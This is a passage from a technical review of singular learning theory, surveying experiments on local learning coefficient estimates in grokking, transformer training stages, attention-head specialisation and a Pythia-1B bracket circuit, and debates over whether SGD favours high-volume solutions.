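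A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients and is a regular model, so λ should be (k + 1)/2. In polynomial regression with degrees up to 1,000 and inputs between −1 and 1, the estimates were lower. On this interval, polynomials with different coefficients can be almost equal. For example, adding 1 to the coefficient of x¹⁰⁰ and subtracting 1 from that of x¹⁰² changes the mean squared error of a perfect fit by less than one millionth. An estimate at an ordinary tolerance misses such directions, as it does with the loss u² + v²/1,000,000. At the highest degrees, the 500 training examples also can't determine all the coefficients. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to different coefficients giving the same function on such a short interval, which would make the model singular, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

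In a third test, autoencoders compressed data that varied in r dimensions through a layer of r units. λ̂ grew linearly with r, with an R² of 0.998. No theory predicts its value in this case. A plain parameter count would also grow linearly, because each extra unit adds 256 weights and a bias.

Lakkapragada also notes in a footnote that, on a task of fitting sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower λ̂ than a generalising linear model built from sine waves. Since the exponent depends on the architecture, one can't identify a memorising network by comparing its λ̂ with that of a different kind of model.

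### An explanation based on overlapping regions

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, explain grokking by a mismatch between two low-loss regions, one for the training examples and one for the validation examples, without ranking regions by complexity. A network groks if its weights enter the training region first and reach the overlap much later. The weights can keep changing after the network has classified every training example correctly because the training loss is still above zero. In their main run, this loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 during this period. If the two regions nearly coincide, the network can't memorise the training examples without generalising, so grokking can't occur.

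Part of this is true by definition, since a network that fits the training data and fails on the validation data must be inside the low-loss region for training and outside the one for validation, but the experimental results do not follow from the definitions. Tian and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of all sums modulo 97, and with a random split it grokked. When they changed only the split, so that a + b and b + a were always on the same side, validation accuracy stayed low in ten runs.

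A random half of the examples contains at least one version of about 75 per cent of the distinct sums, whereas the symmetric split contains only 50 per cent. Loosening the symmetric split raised this coverage, and grokking returned when it reached between 65 and 68 per cent. In random training sets of different sizes, grokking appeared at a coverage of between 64 and 70 per cent. The similar thresholds suggest that the number of distinct sums matters more than the number of examples.

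To probe the overlap, they trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and counted how many memorised, grokked or generalised immediately. On larger datasets, fewer networks memorised and more generalised immediately, as expected if the regions become better aligned. The counts are indirect evidence about the regions, because they also depend on how easily the optimiser reaches each one. The experiments did not measure the regions' volumes or estimate λ̂.

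This account is compatible with the basin-selection one, but the symmetric split could test whether λ̂ tracks generalisation. The sampler uses only training examples, and a network trained on that split continues to train without generalising. If λ̂ still rose to a peak and fell, the fall would reflect continued training rather than a move to a solution that generalises.

### Findings that recur and findings that don't

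The evidence that λ̂ grows in proportion to p in networks that generalise comes from two studies with different architectures, Panickssery and Vaintrob's and *A Basin-Selection Perspective*. λ̂ also grew in proportion to width in *A Basin-Selection Perspective*, but in Panickssery and Vaintrob's earlier study it grew much more slowly than network size. Estimates were also close to known exponents in the polygons and in Lakkapragada's matrix products, which agrees with the tests on much larger linear networks.

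Both modular-addition studies support the claim that memorising solutions have a higher λ̂ than generalising ones. One compared networks trained on different labels, and the other compared different points in the same training run, between which the training loss may also have changed. Neither compared two networks with the same labels and the same training loss.

The other findings rest on one study each. They include the opposing steps in the toy model, the insensitivity of λ̂ to the number of circuits, the lower peak at high learning rates and the failure to grok on a symmetric split. One weak result supports Lakkapragada's waiting-time law, and another changed direction depending on the method of analysis.

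## Records of training in image models, language models and agents

In larger networks, nobody knows the true exponent or can list the possible solutions, so researchers check whether λ̂ changes along with something they can measure separately, such as test accuracy, the model's behaviour, or the damage from deleting one of its parts.

### ResNet18 on CIFAR-10

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and varied one setting of SGD at a time. Momentum, the third setting in the table, adds part of each step to the next.

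| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batches of 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batches of 512 | 20,000 |

Runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Each setting had five runs with different random seeds. Repeating the learning-rate and batch-size experiments with a momentum of 0.9 gave very similar results. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not be used to tell the settings apart.

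The three experiments are not fully independent. In a standard approximation, the strength of SGD noise is proportional to the learning rate, divided by the batch size and by one minus the momentum. The experiments varied this quantity by factors of 40, 64 and 10, so all three may show the same effect of noise.

These results also show only a correlation between λ̂ and accuracy. The optimiser's settings could affect both separately, and nobody changed λ̂ while holding the optimiser fixed. At least two simpler quantities might explain the differences in λ̂.

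One is the size of the weights. ResNet18 normalises the signals after each convolution, so multiplying a convolution's weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is then at right angles to those weights, and every step of plain gradient descent makes them longer:

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

Here η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. A higher learning rate can therefore produce larger weights, and doubling the weights divides the curvature by four. The true λ stays the same, but in chains as short as these, the flatter directions contribute to λ̂ roughly in proportion to their curvature, so larger weights would lower λ̂ even if the function stayed the same. Lau and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and stronger penalties went with lower λ̂, although they should make the weights smaller. This suggests that larger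 weights are not the whole explanation.

The other is the network's confidence. With two classes, a network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and the curvature of the loss with respect to its output is also about 0.01. At a probability of 0.999, both are about 0.001. Both losses would look like zero on most plots, but the curvatures differ by a factor of ten, which could affect λ̂. The experiments did not compare λ̂ with the weight norm or a Hessian measure.

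Lau and colleagues kept the sampler's settings fixed within each set of experiments, so they could not have tuned each network's estimate to fit the pattern. However, they did remove failed estimates by hand.

### Stages in two small transformers

λ̂ can be checked in more detail against a model's behaviour than against its accuracy. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked λ̂ alongside what two small transformers had learned. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no feedforward layers. The other had about 50,000 parameters and performed linear regression on series of pairs (x, y), where y was a noisy linear function of x. The function changed from one series to the next, so the model had to work it out from the earlier pairs. Using earlier parts of the input in this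 way is called in-context learning.

They divided each run into stages at the plateaus of λ̂:

1. Estimate λ̂ at many checkpoints and smooth the curve.
2. Calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step.
3. Place a boundary wherever the slope is zero, or where it comes closest to zero and falls below a chosen threshold.

They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

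| Stage | Training steps | λ̂ | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Rose | The language model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rose | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Fell | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rose | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
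| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Rose | The regression model learned the best guess that ignores earlier pairs, which is zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Rose | It learned to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Fell | It got worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Fell | Many normalisation weights went to zero |

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. This model splits "Dursley" into three tokens, for example. Once the name has appeared, the head helps predict the rest of it when the first token appears again. The head relies on a previous-token head in the layer below. Each run also had a fifth stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

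Some of the matches are close. At the end of LM1, for instance, the language model's predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best score possible from the current token alone. However, the researchers looked for the changes after drawing the boundaries, had many measures to choose from, and did not test how often arbitrary boundaries would have matched as well. They call the match rough and do not claim that changes in λ̂ cause changes in behaviour.

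### The stages in which λ̂ fell

In the usual picture of transitions in the posterior, the loss falls and λ rises. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that there is still no full theoretical account of the stages where this happens.

They suggest a partial explanation for the regression model. Many weights in the last normalisation layer went to zero during LR3 and LR4, and this later spread to earlier layers. Each weight in a normalisation layer multiplies one signal, so once it is zero, the weights that produce that signal can change without affecting the output, just as u is free in the two-weight unit when v is zero. All five regression runs with different seeds went through the same stages.

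The fall in λ̂ in the language model is less well established and has no clear mechanism. It appeared in all five of Hoogland and colleagues' runs, but when Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way, some runs had no such stage. When they raised nβ from 23 to 30 and measured λ̂ on other kinds of text, the fall flattened out on many datasets and came earlier on others. They think the new sampler settings are the more likely cause. If so, the stage boundaries depend partly on the sampler.

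### Comparison with loss and curvature

The regression model's loss curve clearly shows the first two boundaries between stages, but the language model's loss curve does not show its stages in the same way. Hoogland and colleagues also plot the weight norm and its slope, but do not say how well the norm would work as a substitute for the local learning coefficient.

For the regression model, they compared λ̂ with the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the sum of the eigenvalues. The two curvature measures showed only one of the four boundaries. Curvature fell from about step 20,000, while λ̂ was still rising, and rose from about step 120,000, while λ̂ was falling. In the language model, Wang and colleagues found that the sum of the eigenvalues showed the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at 6,500. The sum also kept rising after λ̂ had mostly levelled off.

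So λ̂ was not just tracking total curvature. But this doesn't show that it was measuring higher-order degeneracy, because the two curves can diverge even when the loss is purely quadratic, as in the basin-selection study. The fairest comparison would be with MacKay's effective dimension at the sampler's damping constant, which was 1 in the regression experiments, but neither study calculated it.

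Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the Hessian's rank by counting eigenvalues above a threshold. The count did not reveal the stages, and they consider the result inconclusive. Their fixed threshold was 500, while the damping constant in their sampler was 200/30, or about 7, so the two methods counted very different sets of directions.

Hoogland and colleagues chose the sampler's settings for the regression model by trying a grid of values on the final checkpoint and looking for stable estimates. They checked the choice on some earlier checkpoints, then used the same settings throughout training. The boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the slope threshold, though the procedure is automatic once these are set.

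### How attention heads separate

Wang and colleagues estimated the refined LLC of each of the 16 attention heads in the same language model and training run, holding all other weights fixed. To find out what each head does, they replaced its output with its average and examined the tokens whose loss rose most. They identified two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and 11 "multigram" heads, which store common token sequences, some with gaps.

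The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated by type. Clustering the second layer's curves into two groups put the two induction heads in one group and the six multigram heads in the other. A random choice of two of the eight heads would have had a one in 28 chance of picking both induction heads. Second-layer heads with higher final estimates tended to store more sequences. Those with low estimates had functions that are easier to describe, such as induction or matching brackets.

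Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye because the standard criteria worked poorly with only eight curves per layer. They clustered on two curves per head, one measured on ordinary text and one on computer code. Four clustering algorithms mostly agreed, and the clusters carried over to the three additional models with a few errors. In one of these models, a previous-token head ended up in the current-token group.

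At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on ordinary text, but on code from GitHub one was much higher, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues then removed each head and looked at the predictions that worsened most. More of these involved punctuation and special characters when the removed head was the one with the higher estimate. That head's estimate on code also peaked several thousand steps later than the other's, and tests of in-context learning with either head removed showed the same delay.

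This is stronger evidence than the clustering because the estimates led to a prediction that a different method confirmed. The absolute values are uncertain, as with other data-refined estimates.

A third experiment used text predictions from a one-layer transformer, which can handle only fairly simple sequences, as the data. From LM3 onwards, the estimates for the first layer's multigram heads fell on these data, so Wang and colleagues suspected that those heads were shifting from predicting simple sequences to supporting the second layer. They found some examples by removing heads at different points in training. At step 8,500, a first-layer head helped to predict "ago" after "years", but by the end of training a second-layer head did this instead. Another second-layer head came to depend on the first layer's multigram heads for closing nested brackets, but much less for closing simple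 ones.

Simpler measures would have shown some of this. The sum of Hessian eigenvalues for each head partly separated the types, but one induction head looked like a multigram head. On code, the sum was too noisy to interpret, although some runs that used less compute had been less noisy, so the method may be at fault. Another measure, the rise in loss when a head's output is replaced with its output on a different input, ranked the heads at the end of training in almost the same order as the refined LLC did. It also takes less compute than sampling, and it more clearly picked out one head with an unusual early role. The main advantage of λ̂ was that its curves over time had a clearer shape.

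### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested the link in a model with about a billion parameters. They first identified a circuit (a set of components that work together on a task) without using any geometric measure. The task was to close nested brackets such as ( [ ] ), where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one.

They deleted components, restored them until most of the model's ability returned, and traced how information moved between them. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads and feedforward layers. To check it, they removed the directions that some of these components use to represent which brackets are open. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. The circuit therefore matters to the model's accuracy, though even the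 intact model is right only about 60 per cent of the time.

They then compared geometry with the effect of setting each component's output to zero, which they measured by the change in the model's predictions. The comparisons over training control for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step:

| Geometric measure | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| λ̂, final checkpoint | Effect of deletion, bracket strings | 0.64 |
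| λ̂, final checkpoint | Effect of deletion, natural text with brackets | 0.16 |
| Sum of Fisher eigenvalues, level over training | Effect of deletion | 0.15 |
| Sum of Fisher eigenvalues, change between checkpoints | Change in effect of deletion | 0.51 |
| Estimate at high nβ, change, 118 components outside the circuit | Change in effect of deletion | 0.47 |
| Estimate at high nβ, change, 26 circuit components | Change in effect of deletion | 0.09 |

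The correlation of 0.64 is substantial, but it depends heavily on the data, since it drops to 0.16 on natural text. The correlation of 0.51 is also weak evidence about individual components, because it was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's deletion effect with the median across all components. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend shared by the whole model, although 82 per cent of cases also showed some agreement specific to the component.

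The estimate at high nβ is mostly a count of constrained directions, and it did not follow the circuit's development. An example from Ji and colleagues shows why a count can miss growth in a component's importance. Suppose a component with one weight w outputs sw, and the trained weight is 1. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the loss is ½s²(w − 1)², so λ is 1/2 for every nonzero s. Deleting the component raises the loss by s²/2, which can be any positive number. If a component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, λ stays the same.

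Another difficulty is that deleting several components together can have an effect that deleting each one separately does not reveal. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output a + b − ab with weights a = b = 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero gives 0. The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer compensate for one another in a similar way. Changes in the sum of their Fisher eigenvalues had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of the effects of deleting each head separately, but only 0.03 with the effect of deleting all eight together.

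A much simpler measure, the curvature of the loss as a component's whole output is scaled slightly up or down, predicted the effect of deleting the component better than either λ̂ or the Fisher sum. Its correlation with the effect of deletion was 0.98 for levels and 0.97 for changes. This is not surprising, because deletion scales the same output all the way to zero. With this curvature controlled for, the Fisher sum had almost no remaining association with the effect of deletion.

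Sampling also added little information beyond the Fisher eigenvalues inside the region that preserves the model's predictions. At one high value of nβ, the correction for higher-order terms was typically 0.03 per cent of the quadratic estimate. The quadratic estimate never levelled off. Between the two highest ranges examined, raising nβ/γ by a factor of 100 increased it about 16-fold, because the eigenvalues have no gap between constrained and free directions. The number of constrained directions in a component of Pythia-1B therefore depends on the tolerance, even without considering singularities.

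Standard SGLD left the region altogether in this model, so the results above come from other samplers and from direct calculation. Ji and colleagues used six checkpoints to choose their settings and excluded them from the statistics, which leaves 148. For the same 33 components, the correlation between changes in the Fisher sum and changes in the effect of deletion was 0.55 on both the first and second batches of bracket strings. The study covers only one model and one artificial task.

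### Regret in place of loss

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions to earn reward, and there may be no correct output to compare with its own. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* therefore replaces the loss with regret, which is the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of the agent's policy. Regret is never negative and is zero for an optimal policy, so one can define low-regret regions and their volumes just as one does for the loss. The paper proves that λ, defined from this volume, determines how a form of Bayesian posterior concentrates on policies. With more data, the posterior should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

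The experiment trained agents by gradient descent in a gridworld, a small maze of squares. Regret fell in sudden steps while λ̂ rose, as loss fell while λ̂ rose in the toy model of superposition. The regret curve alone would have been enough to detect these transitions.

The more informative test measured λ̂ only on situations where the earlier and later policies had the same regret. The estimates still differed, so λ̂ contained information about the agent that regret in those situations did not. Curvature can also differ between policies with equal regret, so this result alone does not show that a Hessian measure would have missed the change.

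## Whether gradient descent favours regions of large volume

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner, which weighs all regions of parameter space against each other at once, however far apart they are. SGD updates a single set of weights. Each step depends on the slope of the loss at the current weights and on the examples in the batch, so a region can affect the outcome only if the path comes near it. Murfet and colleagues listed the relation between SGD and the posterior as an open problem in 2020, and it was still open in 2026.

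### When noisy descent samples the posterior

One step of SGD with learning rate η is

w ← w − η∇L(w) + ηξ

where ξ is the error that comes from using a batch in place of all the data. Suppose this error is Gaussian, with the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point. For small η, the weights then follow a Langevin process like the one behind SGLD, and after a long enough time their probability density is proportional to exp(−2L(w)/(ησ²)). With a uniform prior, that is the posterior for 2/(ησ²) examples, if the loss stands in for the training loss. A learning rate of 0.01 and a variance of 0.01 give 20,000 examples.

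Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, review the assumptions behind this correspondence. The usual argument requires even noise and a loss with ordinary curvature in every direction, and neural networks have neither. Uneven noise can also keep the weights circulating around a minimum, so the loss alone does not determine how long they stay in each region. Even with ideal noise, training must run long enough for the weights to cross between regions many times. Levine points out that Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule, but their derivation does not establish how good the approximation is near a degenerate minimum.

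### Drift along a set of perfect solutions

There is now a fairly general argument that gradient descent favours degenerate solutions when the noise is equally strong in every direction. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies a Langevin process that starts at zero loss. The noise is so small compared with the slope of the loss that the process can move only along the set of zero-loss solutions.

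For the loss x²y⁴, the perfect solutions are the two axes, with λ = 1/2 on the y-axis and 1/4 on the x-axis. If the process starts on the y-axis at height y, noise pushes x away from zero and the loss pulls it back, so x fluctuates over a range proportional to 1/y². The valley is wider closer to the crossing, and in Larsson's units the fluctuations produce an average drift of −2/y towards the crossing. This drift grows without limit as y shrinks, so the process reaches the x-axis and stays on it, moving along it. For the loss a²b², where λ is 1/2 everywhere, the process stops at the crossing, which has the higher multiplicity.

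Larsson extends this to any analytic loss by grouping perfect solutions with the same λ and m and deriving a candidate for the motion within each group. The motion can pass between groups only if λ decreases, or if λ stays the same and m increases. It should end at the most degenerate solutions it can reach without leaving the set of perfect solutions. So even in this idealised case, volume affects only the choice between solutions connected to the starting point.

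Larsson has not proved that the process converges to this candidate. The argument also excludes ReLU networks, because their loss is not analytic, and it does not yet cover SGD's noise, which varies with position. Corlouer and colleagues found that a model with such noise describes SGD in linear networks more accurately than one with uniform noise.

Uneven noise causes drift too, but λ does not always explain where it leads. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies a network with two weights that predicts uvx when the true output is x plus random noise. The best solutions form the curve uv = 1. Noiseless descent stops where it first meets the curve, whereas SGD continues along it to u = v = 1 or u = v = −1. One can see why by writing g for the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product uv. A step changes u by −ηvg and v by −ηug, so

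u² − v² becomes (u² − v²)(1 − η²g²)

Noise in the outputs keeps g away from zero, so the imbalance shrinks until u² = v². With a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per batch, the imbalance falls by a factor of e in about 2,500 steps.

The exponent λ is 1/2 at every point of this curve, so it can't explain SGD's motion along it. The points where SGD ends up do have the lowest curvature, and so the widest cross-section. But a Langevin process with even noise would not settle there, because the arms of the curve contain infinite area. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient noise causes systematic motion of this kind for a broad class of continuous symmetries. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) shows that in other cases the noise can attract SGD to simpler subnetworks, which are sparse or have low rank and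 leave more of the parameters unused.

### Getting stuck in flat directions

The gradient noise can also disappear where the theory relies on it. Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, trained models that output Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial and the true output is pure noise. The loss is Q² up to a constant. At a perfect solution, the gradient noise is proportional to the slope of Q, and its covariance is proportional to the Hessian. If the loss is flat to second order in every direction there, the gradient noise is zero.

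They tested this with two losses whose perfect solutions include the line w₁ = 0:

(w₁² + w₂²)² w₁²  and  (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴

With the first loss, the noise keeps moving the weights off the line, where the slope pushes them towards the origin. The runs moved steadily towards it, slowing as they approached. With the second loss, both the slope and the noise vanish on the line, so the runs stopped when they reached it.

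The posterior concentrates at the origin in both cases, but at different rates. For the first loss, λ is 1/2 along the line and 1/3 at the origin. For the second, λ is 1/4 at both and only the multiplicity is higher at the origin, so the posterior concentrates there only logarithmically as data accumulate. Singular learning theory therefore predicts part of the contrast between the two experiments.

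SGD and the Bayesian posterior disagree more clearly in a one-dimensional test. The loss (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ has minima with λ = 1/6 and λ = 1/4, and with enough data the posterior concentrates entirely at the first. SGD runs that began near the second minimum never left it. More runs ended at the first, but only because more starting points lay in its basin of attraction. SGD therefore selected by volume in a sense, but by the volume of the basin rather than that of the low-loss region.

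Corlouer and Macé also report a case that agrees with the theory. For the loss (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ with w₀ = 1.8, almost all of 10,000 runs left the ordinary minimum, where λ is 1/2, for the degenerate one, where it is 1/4. The reason may be instability at the ordinary minimum rather than volume. Near a minimum, descent overshoots by more at every step once the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. With the loss in this form, the curvature at the ordinary minimum is about 336, so at their learning rate of 0.01 the product is about 3.4. By the same calculation, the minimum becomes unstable when w₀ is above 1.58, and they observed escapes above about 1.6.

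### Which solution comes first

Training may also settle on a solution because it is quick to learn. Deep linear networks make this precise, since their training divides into separate modes, one for each singular value of the target matrix. In a network of two matrices with small, balanced initial weights, and with no noise, the strength a of a mode with target value s follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

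A mode that starts at 0.001 reaches half its target at time 1.9 if s = 2 and at time 3.5 if s = 1. The network passes close to a saddle of the loss before it learns each mode.

Corlouer and colleagues added SGD noise to these equations. The noise in a mode peaks before the network has fully learned it. Noise slows the transitions but doesn't change their order. Each mode ends at the same value as under noiseless descent unless the training labels are noisy, in which case its final distribution is approximately the Langevin one. The equations assume that the layers stay balanced, which fixes where the weights lie among the many factorisations of the same matrix, so they don't show whether noise favours the more degenerate factorisations. In experiments without exact balance, the modes were still learned in the same order.

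Some evidence suggests that noise also matters little in larger networks. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Vyas and colleagues on convolutional networks and transformers trained on new data at every step. Training that switched from high noise to low noise ended at the same solution as training with low noise throughout.

Comparing the saddles with Bayesian learning requires a suitable exponent. Loss falls in some directions from a saddle, so the volume of nearby points with loss below the saddle's plus ε does not go to zero as ε shrinks. Levine suggests counting only points whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. Proving that the resulting exponent rises as the loss falls is one of Levine's open problems. A proof would establish, for linear networks, the steps in loss and λ̂ seen in small models.

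A solution can also be slow to reach even when no barrier blocks it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) attributes this to degenerate saddles. Near an ordinary saddle, where the loss falls as −s²/2, the displacement s takes about 7 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 1. Near a degenerate saddle where the loss falls as −s⁴/4, the same growth takes about 500,000 units. Ordinary training could therefore fail to reach a solution beyond such a saddle, even one with a very large volume.

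The optimiser also affects λ̂. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (2024) trained networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing with SGD until λ̂ was stable, then copied each network and continued one copy with natural gradient descent. This method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which lengthens steps in flat directions. λ̂ often rose in that copy, and raising the learning rate of SGD did not have the same effect. Both copies started from the same point, with the same volumes around it, so the optimiser must have caused the difference. The rise may partly reflect natural gradient descent's larger, less steady steps, which can leave the weights away from a minimum.

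### Diffusion on a fractal

Two recent accounts try to relate SGD to volume without following individual runs. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, start from the observation that late in training the weights move more slowly than an ordinary random walk. They model SGD as diffusion through a porous material, with λ as the dimension of the pores, and introduce a second number, the spectral dimension d_s, for how fast SGD spreads through the states it can reach. After time t, the distance travelled should grow as

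t^(d_s/(2λ))

In the long run, the probability of a set of weights should be proportional to exp(−L/D), where D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s) and ξ is the scale at which one measures SGD's motion. This is a posterior whose temperature depends on how easily SGD can move near those weights. The result is local and assumes that λ is roughly constant nearby, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker add that a steady state may not exist.

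They report that power laws fit the motion closely in language and image models, and that d_s never exceeds λ, as the theory requires. The second finding adds little to the first, because they obtain d_s by fitting the exponent of the motion and multiplying it by 2λ̂. So d_s is below λ̂ whenever the exponent is below 1/2, which means the weights moved more slowly than a random walk. For ResNet18 the exponent was 0.004, so doubling the training time would increase the distance by only 0.3 per cent.

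To test this directly, they trained many small networks to separate two interleaved crescents of points, sorted the solutions into clusters and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After they corrected for the temperature, the two distributions nearly matched, with a divergence of 0.009. However, they chose ξ = 0.5 by comparing the theory with the observed SGD distribution. For any ξ below 1, the formula gives faster diffusion where λ is larger, contrary to their interpretation. The experiment does support the weaker conclusion that SGD and the posterior can rank clusters differently.

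### Free energy in the space of functions

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, describe the network by the function it computes and treat the weights as a count of how many settings produce that function. Under squared error, the difference e between the network's function and the target shrinks according to

de/dt = −Me

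where M depends on the current weights and its eigenvalues are the speeds of learning in different directions. A second matrix, B, measures how quickly the number of settings falls off in each direction. With training noise of variance σ², the free energy contains the term

(σ²/2) log det(M⁻¹ + B)

This term is smallest when M is fastest in the directions where the number of parameter settings falls off most slowly. For example, suppose the speeds are 4 and 1 and the eigenvalues of B are 1 and 3. Pairing speed 4 with eigenvalue 1 gives a determinant of 1.25 × 4 = 5, while pairing it with eigenvalue 3 gives 3.25 × 2 = 6.5. Noise should therefore push a network towards learning fastest in the directions that the most parameter settings can realise.

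If this is right, a region's volume is related to how easily training reaches it, because volume affects what a network learns quickly. The effect is proportional to σ² and vanishes without noise, so it can be tested. For ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues also argue that smooth functions are the ones that many parameter settings produce. Their derivation assumes even noise in function space, which arises when large random errors in the labels dominate. They acknowledge that ordinary batch noise is different.

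### Changing which solution a network learns

*Patterning* reports the most relevant experiment, which tested how changing the training data affects which solution SGD finds. It used small transformers that classify strings of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, so two rules fit the data perfectly. Nested checks the nesting, while Equal-Count only checks that the totals match. The omitted strings reveal which rule a network has learned, because only Nested classifies them correctly.

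Wang and Murfet wanted to change the λ of each solution. For 30 trained networks that covered the range between the two rules, they used sampling to estimate how λ̂ would respond if one example had more weight in the loss. Two types of string stood out, and both rules reject both types. "Almost nested" strings are correct apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and closing parentheses are ahead in the running count for more of their length. Wang and Murfet added artificial strings of one type or the other to the data, measured λ̂ on 15 existing networks, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

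| Training data | Change in λ̂ | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | Fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise λ̂ for Equal-Count but lowered it for both rules. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for their linear estimate. λ̂ still fell more for Nested than for Equal-Count, and more networks learned Nested.

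This is an intervention, so it is better evidence than a correlation along a training run. But there were only two altered datasets, and the direction would match in both by chance one time in four. The added strings also change the gradients from the first step, so they could have made one rule quicker to learn. The proportions do not look like those of a posterior either. With 10,000 examples and two solutions of equal loss, a difference of 2 in λ would give odds of 100 million to one, yet on the original data some networks learned one rule and some learned the other. Either the two values of λ are very close, or other terms in the free energy offset the difference, or SGD does not sample the posterior. *Patterning* describes the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis.

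### Skalse's criticism

Even if SGD favours large volumes, that alone does not explain why the functions it favours generalise. Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain this either. The functions a Bayesian learner favours depend on its prior and on the map from parameters to functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map, including maps under which implausible functions take up the most volume. The theorems guarantee good predictions given enough data, but generalisation is unsurprising in that case.

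Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials up to degree four, with the coefficient of x^k equal to a product of k + 1 parameters. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler functions through the same data point. This is wrong by the rules for sums and products. If the data determine the whole polynomial, each coefficient adds 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for all of these functions, and the multiplicity slightly favours the constant function 1 (11, against 7 for x⁴). With only the single data point, λ is 1/2 at every solution. Skalse's argument still holds because other models do give a complex function a lower λ than a simpler one. In a model built by Lau and colleagues, for example, a random lookup table has a lower λ than the identity.

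Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ is calculated from the prior and the map, so both are part of the theory. λ does depend on the map, but a theorem that holds for every map cannot show that a neural network's map is a good one.

In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from gaps such as the difference between the posterior and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people actually use. Murfet conceded that the theory is far from answering this because it has few results specific to neural networks, and Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also said that some expository writing had given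 readers the wrong impression, but still considers it progress to reduce the second question to why λ is low for networks on natural data.

One commenter's partial answer was that a larger network has spare units when it fits data generated by a small one, and spare units lower λ. Volume would then favour functions that small networks can compute. Skalse replied that this assumes small networks describe the world well, which is much of what needs explaining.

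They also disagree about how much SGD differs from Bayesian learning. Skalse considers the difference unimportant, because experiments have found the two to be similar, and thinks networks generalise because more parameter settings compute simple functions. The random-guessing experiments, in which SGD generalised better than random networks that fit the same data, are evidence against that view. Murfet thinks the difference is larger. Another commenter thought the difference was needed to explain why networks sometimes memorise modular addition. Skalse answered that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, and asked whether SGD finds it more often than that probability implies. In a later exchange, a defender of the theory agreed that it does not explain why SGD generalises, but expected posterior probabilities to determine much of what SGD does.

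### An experiment to separate volume from access

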